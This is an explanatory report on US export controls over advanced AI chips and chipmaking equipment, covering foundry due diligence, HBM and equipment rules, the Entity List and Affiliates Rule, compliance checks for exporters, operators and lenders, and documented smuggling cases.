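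Microsoft was among the first companies to get chips into the country in large numbers. It said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under licenses from the Biden administration. In September 2025, the Trump administration had let it ship newer chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, or about 5,000 of the processors in Nvidia's GB300 racks, measured by TPP.

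On November 19, 2025, Commerce approved sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided it met what Commerce called rigorous security and reporting requirements.

Counted as single processors, 35,000 GB300s have a combined TPP of about 2.1 billion. The Diffusion Rule's standard allowance for an entire second-tier country was 790 million through 2027, so each company received more than two and a half times that in one approval. A company that BIS had vetted could have bought more under the old rule, up to 5.06 billion. The 35,000 chips need less than 100 megawatts, a small fraction of what the Abu Dhabi campus is supposed to use, so the UAE will need many more approvals to fill it.

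Supporters of these sales can point out that, in exchange for them, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Critics worry that the UAE still has close ties with China, and that American companies will move computing power and valuable model weights to a country where the US government has less control over them. Licensing in stages addresses part of this concern because BIS can refuse the next batch if a buyer breaks the conditions, but it is much less useful once the buyer has all the chips it needs.

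### Approving a data center once

A data center receives chips for years, and applying for a new license each time is slow. In October 2024, BIS created an alternative called data center validated end-user status. An operator applies once for each site, and if BIS and other agencies approve the application, sellers can ship the agreed items there without individual licenses. BIS has run a similar program for other facilities in China and India since 2007, but the data center version excludes sites in D:5 countries and Macau.

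Applicants must describe their owners, customers, physical security and network security, and how they will keep restricted users out. They must let US officials inspect the site, and the host government may also have to give assurances. The Diffusion Rule split the status into one version for companies from first-tier countries and another for everyone else. Rescinding that rule should return the program to roughly its 2024 form.

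Operators don't seem to have used the validated end-user program much. The large Gulf approvals of 2025 were ordinary licenses, and an operator in Singapore or Malaysia had no reason to go through the review while sellers could ship chips there freely. The five-country requirement gives such operators a reason to apply. Validated status would let a Malaysian company receive chips on nearly the same terms as its American competitors, and it could also be the basis for the "trusted access" that Singapore wants. It would be little help to the operators under the most pressure, because a data center that earns most of its money from ByteDance will have trouble showing that it keeps restricted users out.

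## Controls on making advanced chips

China would have less reason to buy or rent American AI chips if it could make enough of its own. For this reason, the October 2022 controls covered production as well as sales. BIS tries to stop foreign factories from making AI chips for Chinese designers and to keep Chinese factories from getting the memory and machines needed to make such chips.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

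Many companies design chips and pay another company, called a foundry, to make them. US rules have barred TSMC, the largest foundry, from making chips for Huawei since September 2020. In late 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a TSMC die inside, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company.

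TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million of these dies (TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*). Each Huawei 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs, two and a half times what Huawei planned to make in 2026. Both sides deny that TSMC supplied Huawei through Sophgo (heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. That April, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation.

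The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to prevent this kind of order in October 2023, when it told foundries to be suspicious of any chip that had more than 50 billion transistors and came with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that most AI chips use. But a foundry often delivers bare dies to another company, which packages them and adds the memory. A customer could order a die with fewer than 50 billion transistors and have someone else combine two of them in one package. BIS also concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the 3A090 limits on their own. Foundries couldn't easily check this, because their contracts might forbid them to study a customer's design file, and the file may not show how fast the chip will be.

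### The presumption

Companies had to comply with the Foundry Due Diligence rule from January 31, 2025. It requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip is controlled under 3A090.a if it is made with a "16/14 nanometer" process or a more advanced one, or if it has non-planar transistors, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Foundries have used such processes for over a decade, so the presumption also covers chips for phones, laptops and cars.

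At first, a chip still presumed to be a 3A090.a chip needed a license for export to any country. BIS rescinded that worldwide requirement in November 2026. Such a chip now needs a license only when an actual 3A090.a chip would, for example if it is going to Malaysia or to a Chinese company.

A foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways, one of which depends on who designed the chip. BIS named 33 "approved" designers in the rule, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek, and a foundry can accept their classification of their own chips. A foundry can do the same for an "authorized" designer, which BIS has not vetted individually. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, such as Japan or Germany. It can't be located in Macau or a D:5 country or have its ultimate parent there, and it must agree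 to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended authorized status to be temporary. It was due to end on April 13, 2026, for designers that hadn't applied for approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31. A designer that applies on the last day keeps its status for 180 days, until late June 2027. If BIS hasn't approved the designer by then, its foundry has to rely on one of the other two ways, even if BIS caused the delay.

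Both of the other ways require the finished package to have fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* gives roughly the same range. The foundry can confirm the transistor count if it packages the chip itself outside the D:5 countries and Macau. Otherwise, one of 24 packaging companies on a BIS list can confirm it.

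The company estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each logic die by the number of transistors per square millimeter that the process can produce, then adding up the dies. TSMC's 7-nanometer process typically produces roughly 91 million transistors per square millimeter, so a package reaches 30 billion with about 330 square millimeters of silicon. The foundry knows the die area and transistor density, so a customer can't easily lie about them. Dies in the same package count together, so splitting a design into two small dies within it doesn't lower the count. The rule doesn't stop a customer from wiring separate packages together on a circuit board.

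### What foundries report

Foundries must report to BIS every three months on the 3A090.a and presumed 3A090.a chips they make for authorized designers. Each report identifies the designer and lists the products sold and the quantity of each. It also includes a vetting form with questions about warning signs, such as doubts that the designer is a legitimate business, a match with a US screening list, a freight company as the final destination or a customer that pays too much. If the foundry answers yes to any question and can't resolve the concern, it must investigate further before going ahead.

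The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while there are many designers and packagers. Foundries don't have to report on approved designers, so BIS gets regular information only about newer and less familiar customers.

### What the November 2026 rule closed

The remote access rule removed both transistor-count routes for designers in certain countries. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a Korean trade paper, this applies to a designer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent's headquarters in:

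- a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, which includes China, Russia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil

A foundry can now overcome the presumption for such a designer only if the designer is approved or authorized. The table includes both this change and the older conditions for the two lists.

| Designer's headquarters | Can BIS approve it? | Can it be authorized? | Can its foundry use a transistor count? |
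|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Germany or Taiwan | Yes | Yes, for now | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore or Malaysia | Yes | No | No |
| Vietnam or the UAE | Yes | No | No |
| China or Russia | No | No | No |

Israel is in Country Group D:4 but may still be able to use the transistor-count routes, because the Bureau of Industry and Security says the change applies to places that need a license for AI chips.

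The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia that designs chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. A front company could still register in the Philippines, where the foundry can use a transistor count. But BIS expects foundries to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, and the Commerce Department can add countries to the license list.

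The effect on real Chinese designers may be much larger. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes with a 3-nanometer process, has about 19 billion transistors. Before November 2026, TSMC could overcome the presumption by having a company on the approved packaging list confirm the transistor count. Now it apparently can't, so it would need a license to send Xiaomi a phone chip. BIS normally presumes it will deny licenses for 3A090.a chips going to China, but it says the change gives the government "critical oversight", which suggests it wants to review these orders rather than refuse all of them. BIS could avoid much disruption by telling foundries how it will treat ordinary phone and car chips.

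Foundries and packagers outside China will lose some business too. Six of the 24 listed packagers are Korean, including Samsung. The transistor-count routes were used mainly by smaller designers that hadn't obtained approval.

### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so designers place high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, beside the processor. Memory makers build HBM by stacking thin memory dies and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. This is hard because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. Only SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make the newest types in large quantities.

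In December 2024, BIS added HBM to the control list as 3A090.c. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the rule as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry. The entry covers memory that can move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its area. This includes even HBM2E, which is several years behind the best memory. A stack of HBM2E moves about 460 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimeters, so it moves about 4.2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter.

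The export control on high-bandwidth memory, 3A090.c, doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor. For example, each H200 that Nvidia sells to China under license comes with six stacks of much newer memory than China can buy separately under 3A090.c.

Memory can limit how many AI chips China makes even if it has enough processors. Each Huawei 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the 600,000 that Huawei planned for 2026 would use 4.8 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading maker of this memory, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 chips. Huawei could fill the gap with foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 control, but only until the stockpile runs out.

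### Chipmaking equipment

Making a modern chip takes hundreds of steps, and a few companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan build most of the machines for the hardest ones. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, which uses light to project the circuit pattern onto silicon. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

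The Chinese foundry SMIC uses ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. These can't print the smallest features in one exposure, so SMIC exposes the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. It can make 7-nanometer chips this way, but each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, so SMIC gets fewer working chips from each machine.

In October 2022, BIS began to require licenses for American equipment going to advanced Chinese factories. It also barred Americans from supporting those factories without a license, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers. The controls would have done little if Chinese factories could buy similar machines from Japan and the Netherlands, so the US government spent months persuading both governments to adopt their own. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did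 the same for ASML's better DUV machines that September and for two older models a year later.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made equipment through its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose controls it considered adequate. The exemption made cooperation easier, but it let allies partly decide how strict the system would be.

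The largest gap in the controls is the servicing of machines already sold. Chinese factories have hundreds of legally purchased DUV lithography machines, which need regular adjustment and new parts. American engineers generally can't service them at advanced Chinese factories, but Japanese and Dutch companies have had more freedom to do so. A ban on new machines does little to reduce current output while the old ones still run.

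Chinese toolmakers can also buy foreign parts, such as pumps, valves and optical components, to build replacements for the machines China can't import. Because many controls depend on what a particular factory makes, a company can order equipment for an older plant and later move it to a more advanced one.

### Foreign-owned plants in China

Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC have large factories in China. For years they could import American equipment under validated end-user status, the standing approval that BIS now also offers to data centers. Samsung makes storage memory in Xi'an, SK hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and storage memory in Dalian, and TSMC makes older types of logic chips in Nanjing.

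BIS announced in August 2025 that it would end this status for the two Korean companies on December 31, and TSMC received a similar notice for Nanjing. BIS said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. It expected about 1,000 more license applications a year. The companies worried that a late license for one part could stop a production line. The government replaced the old status with annual licenses for 2026, which require the companies to get each year's equipment approved in advance.

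Annual licenses give the US government more control over what enters the plants, and more leverage over South Korea and Taiwan. They also make it hard to plan a factory that will operate for decades. Closing the plants would hurt buyers everywhere, because Samsung and SK hynix make a large share of their memory in China. It would also leave customers in China to Chinese competitors such as CXMT.

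### How much China can make

China's own output has grown since 2022, but not as fast as sales of Huawei's chips might suggest. TechInsights took apart several 910Cs in 2025 and found TSMC dies and older memory from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The sample is too small to show how many 910Cs contain foreign parts, but it does show that a Huawei chip wasn't necessarily manufactured in China. Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

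SMIC's technology is still improving. In December 2025, TechInsights found that SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with a denser version of its 7-nanometer process, which is still well short of the 5-nanometer processes at TSMC and Samsung. The Kirin doesn't show that SMIC can make large AI chips cheaply, because a phone processor is much smaller, so a given number of defects ruins a smaller share of the dies on a wafer.

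Huawei has announced its own high-bandwidth memory for the Ascend 950 series, with a stated speed of 4,000 gigabytes per second in the 950DT, compared with 4,800 in the H200. If Chinese factories can make that memory in volume, 3A090.c will matter much less, but a published specification is little evidence that they can. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced working chips, and that 2030 was a realistic date for it to do so.

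The controls on production therefore seem to have limited the number of AI chips China can make more than the quality of its best design. They will probably reduce that number further as Huawei uses up its stock of TSMC dies and foreign memory, unless SMIC and CXMT, which both need equipment to expand, do so quickly enough to replace those supplies.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a bill in Congress meant to close the gaps in the equipment controls. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on April 2, 2026, with cosponsors from both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the House bill on April 22.

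The bill would ban exports of certain "chokepoint" machines to anywhere in China, whoever the buyer is. Tom's Hardware reports that these include the immersion DUV machines that SMIC depends on. It also reports that an amendment removed a ban on cryogenic etching tools, which makers of storage memory use to cut deep, narrow holes.

The bill would also restrict five companies by name: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and the storage-memory maker YMTC. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains that the controls would apply to whole companies and their affiliates, so SMIC couldn't order a machine for an older plant and then move it. The sponsors also argue in the findings of a March draft (Office of Rep. Maggie Goodlander, *MATCH Act*, 2026) that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components.

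The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt similar controls. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines through the foreign direct product rule. This could end ASML's sales and servicing in China and put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The Dutch government opposes the bill because it thinks each country should decide its own export controls, and members of the Dutch parliament have backed it (凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026)). ASML, which gets about 20% of this year's sales from China, argues that a cutoff would speed up the development of Chinese equipment. It probably would to some extent, but Beijing has been funding this development since long before the bill, and new Chinese machines wouldn't immediately replace the parts and service that existing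 ones need. A more serious objection is that Washington relies on Dutch and Japanese officials to license and inspect equipment, and they may do less if it overrules them.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* emphasizes that a statute would make the equipment controls almost permanent, which would keep a president from trading them away in talks with Beijing. It would also make mistakes harder to correct, which matters because a list of machines and companies can go out of date quickly.

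On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill might be delayed until the next year. The bill was added to the defense bill later that day, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, then reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

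## What companies must check, record and report

BIS reviews a sale of AI chips in advance only if someone applies for a license. Otherwise the companies involved decide for themselves whether the sale is legal, and they may have to defend that decision years later. An exporter usually works through these steps:

1. Classify the product under the Commerce Control List.
2. Check whether that classification needs a license for the country where the product will end up.
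3. Identify the buyer, the end user and any companies in between, and find out where their ultimate parents have their headquarters.
4. Establish what the end user will do with the chips and who else will have access to them.
5. Look for signs that any of this information is false.
6. Apply for a license, or write down why the sale doesn't need one.
7. File any reports that are due and keep the records.

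A seller can do the first two steps with a data sheet and the regulations. The next three depend heavily on what the customer tells the seller, and a dishonest customer will lie about these points.

### The Entity List

Each entry on the Entity List states which goods the organization needs a license to receive and how BIS will review applications. Most entries cover everything subject to the EAR, so a listed company usually needs a license even for an H20, which is below the 3A090 thresholds, or an ordinary American power supply.

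Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide who goes on the Entity List. They need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organization has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The organization need not have broken any law. A majority can add an organization, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

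Exporters can search the Entity List together with other US government lists in a free database, the Consolidated Screening List. But a listed company can register a new firm under another name in a few days, so a search by name misses many buyers. In June 2024, BIS responded by listing eight addresses in Hong Kong, so exporters need a license to supply any company using one of them.

The license requirement applies when a listed organization buys the goods, receives them in transit or is the end user. It is less clear whether it applies to a listed company that only rents computing time, since that company never receives the chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes requirements for chip recipients to screen their own customers to prevent remote access by parties on US lists or with ties to foreign militaries.

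### Warning signs in an order for AI chips

On May 13, 2025, BIS published guidance on AI chips. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs, known as red flags. Several concern the customer's history and address:

- It never received advanced AI chips before October 2022, or its orders have grown a great deal since then.
- It has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
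- Its address is a home, a law office or a virtual office, or is close to that of a company on a US screening list.
- The final recipient on the paperwork is a freight company, a bank or some other business that wouldn't need large numbers of AI chips.
- It won't say where its headquarters or its parent's headquarters are, or nobody knows where the chips will be installed.

The seller should also be suspicious if the data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, or if a cloud provider can't confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China.

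A seller that sees a warning sign has to ask questions, and it can go ahead with the sale if the answers resolve the concern. If they don't, it should either drop the sale or give BIS the facts in a license application.

Most companies that rent out AI chips entered the business after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the warning sign of having made no purchases before October 2022 applies to a large share of honest buyers. Checking whether a buyer has the infrastructure to run the chips is more useful. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a shell company with a rented office has nowhere to run a hundred such servers.

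BIS also recommends that sellers get the data center to state in writing that it can run the servers and that the end user is authorized to operate there. It suggests confirming this with a visit or an independent auditor. The guidance advises extra scrutiny of data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of such servers. That threshold is now a poor guide to which customers matter, because about one megawatt of H200s is enough to reach the section 744.24 limit on rentals to Chinese companies.

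Most of these checks began as recommendations, but in the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence." BIS's summary of the rule doesn't explain how much checking is enough, so the May 2025 guidance is still the most useful list of checks a company has.

### Training models for military users

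The May 2025 guidance also deals with companies that train AI models for customers headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. BIS warns that three activities may need a license if a company knows that the model will support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction:

- sending chips to a cloud provider that will train the model
- changing the use of chips already in a data center in order to train it
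- providing any service or support for the training, if the company or person doing so counts as a "U.S. person"

According to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement*, the phrase "for or on behalf of" a Chinese party also covers indirect arrangements.

This control still matters after the remote access rule because it applies to any amount of computing power. An operator that rents 50 H200s to a Chinese company is far below the limit in section 744.24, but it may need a license if it knows the customer is building a model for military intelligence. The control's restriction on support doesn't require a shipment, so it seems to cover an American cloud company that helps train such a model in Texas.

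Its weakness is that it depends on a company knowing what the model is for. Developers train general-purpose models before anyone has decided most of their uses, and other people can adapt a published model without asking the developer. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for intelligence work, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. A cloud provider that had rented out chips to train a similar Chinese model could probably say truthfully that it knew of no military purpose.

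BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for this kind of training even if the company has not broken any rules. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares this to a "secondary sanction", a penalty that a government uses to discourage foreigners from dealings outside its jurisdiction.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

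US export controls can also apply to Huawei chips, which a data center operator might buy if it can't get Nvidia's. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bans dealing in items connected with a known violation. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips probably made in violation of US export controls.

BIS says the foreign direct product rule probably covers every advanced AI chip that a Chinese company designs. The designer would therefore have needed a license to send the design to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. The involvement of Huawei or certain other companies on the Entity List could also require a license. BIS concludes that there is a "high probability" of a violation, the same phrase the EAR use to define knowledge. Anyone who has read the guidance and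 still uses the chips would therefore struggle to claim they didn't know.

The three listed chips are only examples. The same presumption covers any chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds and comes from a company headquartered in China, so Huawei's newer models may be covered even though they aren't listed. BIS advises buyers to ask their supplier to confirm that BIS authorized both the transfer of the design and the delivery of the chips. Huawei is unlikely to be able to confirm this. The one clear exception is for companies that obtain a chip only to analyze it, for example by taking it apart.

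BIS has little power to stop a Chinese company from using Ascend chips in China. China's commerce ministry warned in May 2025 that anyone who helped carry out the BIS guidance might be violating Chinese law, which puts multinational companies in China in a difficult position. The guidance probably has more effect outside China. A week after BIS issued it, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project based on Ascend chips, and the government withdrew the announcement within about a day.

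### The Affiliates Rule

Exports to a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List don't currently need a license just because of its parent, provided the subsidiary is a separate legal entity and isn't listed itself. In September 2025, BIS tried to change this with the Affiliates Rule, under which a company takes on its owners' restrictions if organizations on the Entity List, or certain other lists, together own at least 50% of it.

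| Owners of the buyer | Would the rule cover the buyer? |
|---|---|
| One listed company owns 50% | Yes |
| Two listed companies own 30% and 20% | Yes, because BIS adds their shares together |
| Two listed companies own 30% and 19% | No, but the ownership is a warning sign |
| A listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the buyer | Yes, because the rule covers the holding company too |

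If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to the buyer.

The rule would make it much less useful for a listed company to set up a new subsidiary. But it counts shares, which are only a rough measure of control. Two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of a business would together reach the limit even if they were rivals that never cooperated, while one that owns 45% could choose the whole board and still be under it.

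The Affiliates Rule would also create a lot of work for exporters, because many countries don't publish who owns private companies. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a license application has to state the percentage that listed parties own and how the applicant worked it out. An applicant that can't find the percentage has to name the listed owners, describe its research and explain why the research failed. ArentFox Schiff hopes that BIS will accept a public internet search from small exporters, but BIS hasn't specified how much research it expects.

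China objected strongly to the rule. On October 9, 2025, it announced much broader export controls on rare earths, and three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to a truce under which each side would suspend its new measures for a year. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) carried out the American part from November 10. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce.

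The Affiliates Rule is suspended and will take effect again if BIS does nothing. An exporter that takes an order in December for delivery in February should therefore check the buyer's owners now.

The rule would add less than it seems to for the most advanced AI chips, because companies with a parent headquartered in China already need a license wherever they are. It would matter more for joint ventures outside China that are half-owned by listed Chinese companies. It would also matter for goods that 3A090 doesn't cover, such as H20s and networking equipment and spare parts for data centers.

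### Reports and records

A company that exports chips from the United States normally reports the shipment through the government's online Automated Export System, giving the chips' classification and any license number. BIS learns little from these reports about AI chips that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia, since those chips never leave an American port.

The remote access rule partly fills this gap by requiring sellers to report the chips they send to American companies in Malaysia and the other four added countries. BIS calls the report an "Exclusion Note" and warns that the filing instructions may change. BIS grants the exemption from the license requirement only if the seller meets the reporting requirements, so a seller that skips the report risks losing the exemption.

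Companies must keep records of transactions under the EAR for five years. The period starts with the export, any later reexport or diversion that the company knows about, or the end of the transaction, whichever comes last. If a seller ships servers in 2026 and knows that the buyer moved them to another country in 2029, it must keep its records until 2034. These records include contracts, invoices, letters, emails and notes. A careful seller also keeps the dated results of its list searches and the customer's answers to its questions, since these are its best evidence of what it knew at the time.

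BIS estimates that a license application takes 29.7 minutes to submit and that keeping records takes less than a minute. These figures may be fair for filling out a form and saving a file, but they are a poor guide to the work of finding out who owns a company in, for example, Shenzhen.

### A Malaysian order for 1,000 chips

Suppose a Malaysian data center operator orders 1,000 H200s from a Taiwanese server maker and plans to rent them to a Chinese AI company. A bank in Singapore is lending the operator the money. The chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, above the 12 million limit in section 744.24.

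The server maker needs a license whoever the tenant is, because the chips are going to Malaysia and the operator isn't American. The details determine whether it also needs one for the end use:

| Arrangement | License because of Malaysia? | License under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant rents all 1,000 chips | Yes | Yes |
| The tenant rents 700, and Malaysian companies rent the rest | Yes | No, at 11.1 million TPP |
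| The tenant rents 700 and already has 100 at a linked site | Yes | Yes, at 12.7 million TPP |
| The tenant rents all 1,000, only to recommend videos | Yes | No |
| The operator is American, and the tenant rents all 1,000 | No, but reports are due | Yes |

#### What the seller must find out

The server maker should first check who owns the operator. If the operator's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, BIS will presume it should deny the application instead of weighing it case by case. The server maker also needs to know who the tenant is, where the tenant's parent is headquartered and how many chips the tenant will use, including chips it already rents from the same operator. It should check all these companies, and any freight company involved, against the US lists.

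The server maker then has to test the answers. At about 1.3 megawatts, the order is well below BIS's 10-megawatt figure, but the server maker should still confirm that the building has the power and cooling for 125 servers. If the operator won't name its tenant, the server maker can't leave the question blank, because BIS says that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid a license requirement.

#### What the operator must find out

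The operator can learn more easily than the seller who uses the chips and for what. It has to find out whether the tenant will rent the chips to anyone else, and it has to add up what it provides to restricted companies across its linked sites. It also needs a copy of the server maker's license, because the license may limit who can use the chips.

These checks continue after delivery. If the tenant starts with 700 chips and asks for 100 more a year later, the operator needs its own license before agreeing to the request.

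The operator should also check the history of the chips it already has. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which never lapsed, covers servers and the related .z items. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* adds that it covers the less powerful chips in 3A090.b. An operator that bought used servers from such a subsidiary may therefore own illegally exported chips.

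According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS is letting genuine data center operators that otherwise follow the EAR continue to use, store, service or dispose of chips they already had, but only "until further notice". This relief doesn't cover new chip orders.

#### What the lender must find out

The bank never handles the chips, but General Prohibition 10 also forbids anyone to "finance" an item when they know of a violation. The relief for data center operators covers use, storage, disposal and servicing but doesn't list financing, so it may not protect the bank.

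The bank should see the license before it pays out the loan, and check that the tenant and the number of chips match the application. It should also ask whether the operator uses Huawei's Ascend chips. It can require the operator to report any change of tenant, which would give the bank some warning if the use of the chips changes.

The rules also affect the bank's chances of recovering its loan. If BIS refuses the license, the operator may have no tenant and no income to repay it. If the operator defaults after delivery, the bank may want to seize and sell the servers, but selling them to another Malaysian company would be an in-country transfer and would need a license. An American company buying them for its own use in Malaysia wouldn't need one, so American cloud companies may be able to buy such servers cheaply.

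### Deadlines after the November 2026 rule

The official texts set most of these deadlines as a number of days from November 19, 2026, when BIS published the remote access rule. According to Morrison Foerster, shipments already on the way get a conditional 30-day allowance. The thirtieth day is Saturday, December 19, so a cautious seller would finish by then instead of waiting until Monday.

BIS writes in one place that the Affiliates Rule suspension lasts "through" January 10 and in another "until" January 10, so it is unclear whether the rule applies on that day. An exporter can avoid the problem by treating the rule as back in force on January 10.

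| Date | What happens | How the official texts set the date |
|---|---|---|
| December 21, 2026 | The allowance for shipments already on the way ends | 30 days from November 19, moved from Saturday to Monday |
| January 10, 2027 | The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends, unless BIS extends it again | BIS names the date |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments on the remote access rule are due | 60 days from November 19, moved by one day because January 18 is a federal holiday |
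| February 17, 2027 | Data centers that already provided restricted companies with computing power above the limit need a license to continue | 90 days from November 19 |

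## How chips reach China despite the rules

Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips have reached China without a license, and Nvidia no longer disputes this. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged to senators on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. The dispute is now over how many chips have reached China and who should have noticed.

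### The usual routes

Selling a chip to a buyer in Texas requires no export license, and until November 2026 selling one to a buyer in Malaysia usually didn't either. Smugglers try to disguise sales to China as sales like these. In the cases prosecutors have brought, the real customers were in China, but a company elsewhere placed the order and said the chips were for itself or another permitted buyer. That company could be a shell or a real business letting its name be used. The chips then went on to China, sometimes through another country and often with false paperwork.

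Chips may pass through several honest companies before they reach China, since Nvidia sells many of them to server makers, which sell to distributors and cloud companies. According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), Huang testified that the chips probably leaked from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That describes the supply chain fairly, but it is only a partial defense, because a seller that sees warning signs has to ask questions even if the suspicious company is several sales away.

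The profits are large. A smuggler who bought 100 servers with eight H200s each for $400,000 per server and sold them in mainland China at the October 2026 price of roughly $900,000 would make about $50 million before other expenses.

### Operation Gatekeeper

On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network based partly in Houston. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. According to the announcement, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that is between 5,300 and 6,400 chips.

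Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. They and others falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Hsu's sentencing was set for February 18, 2026, and he faced up to 10 years in prison.

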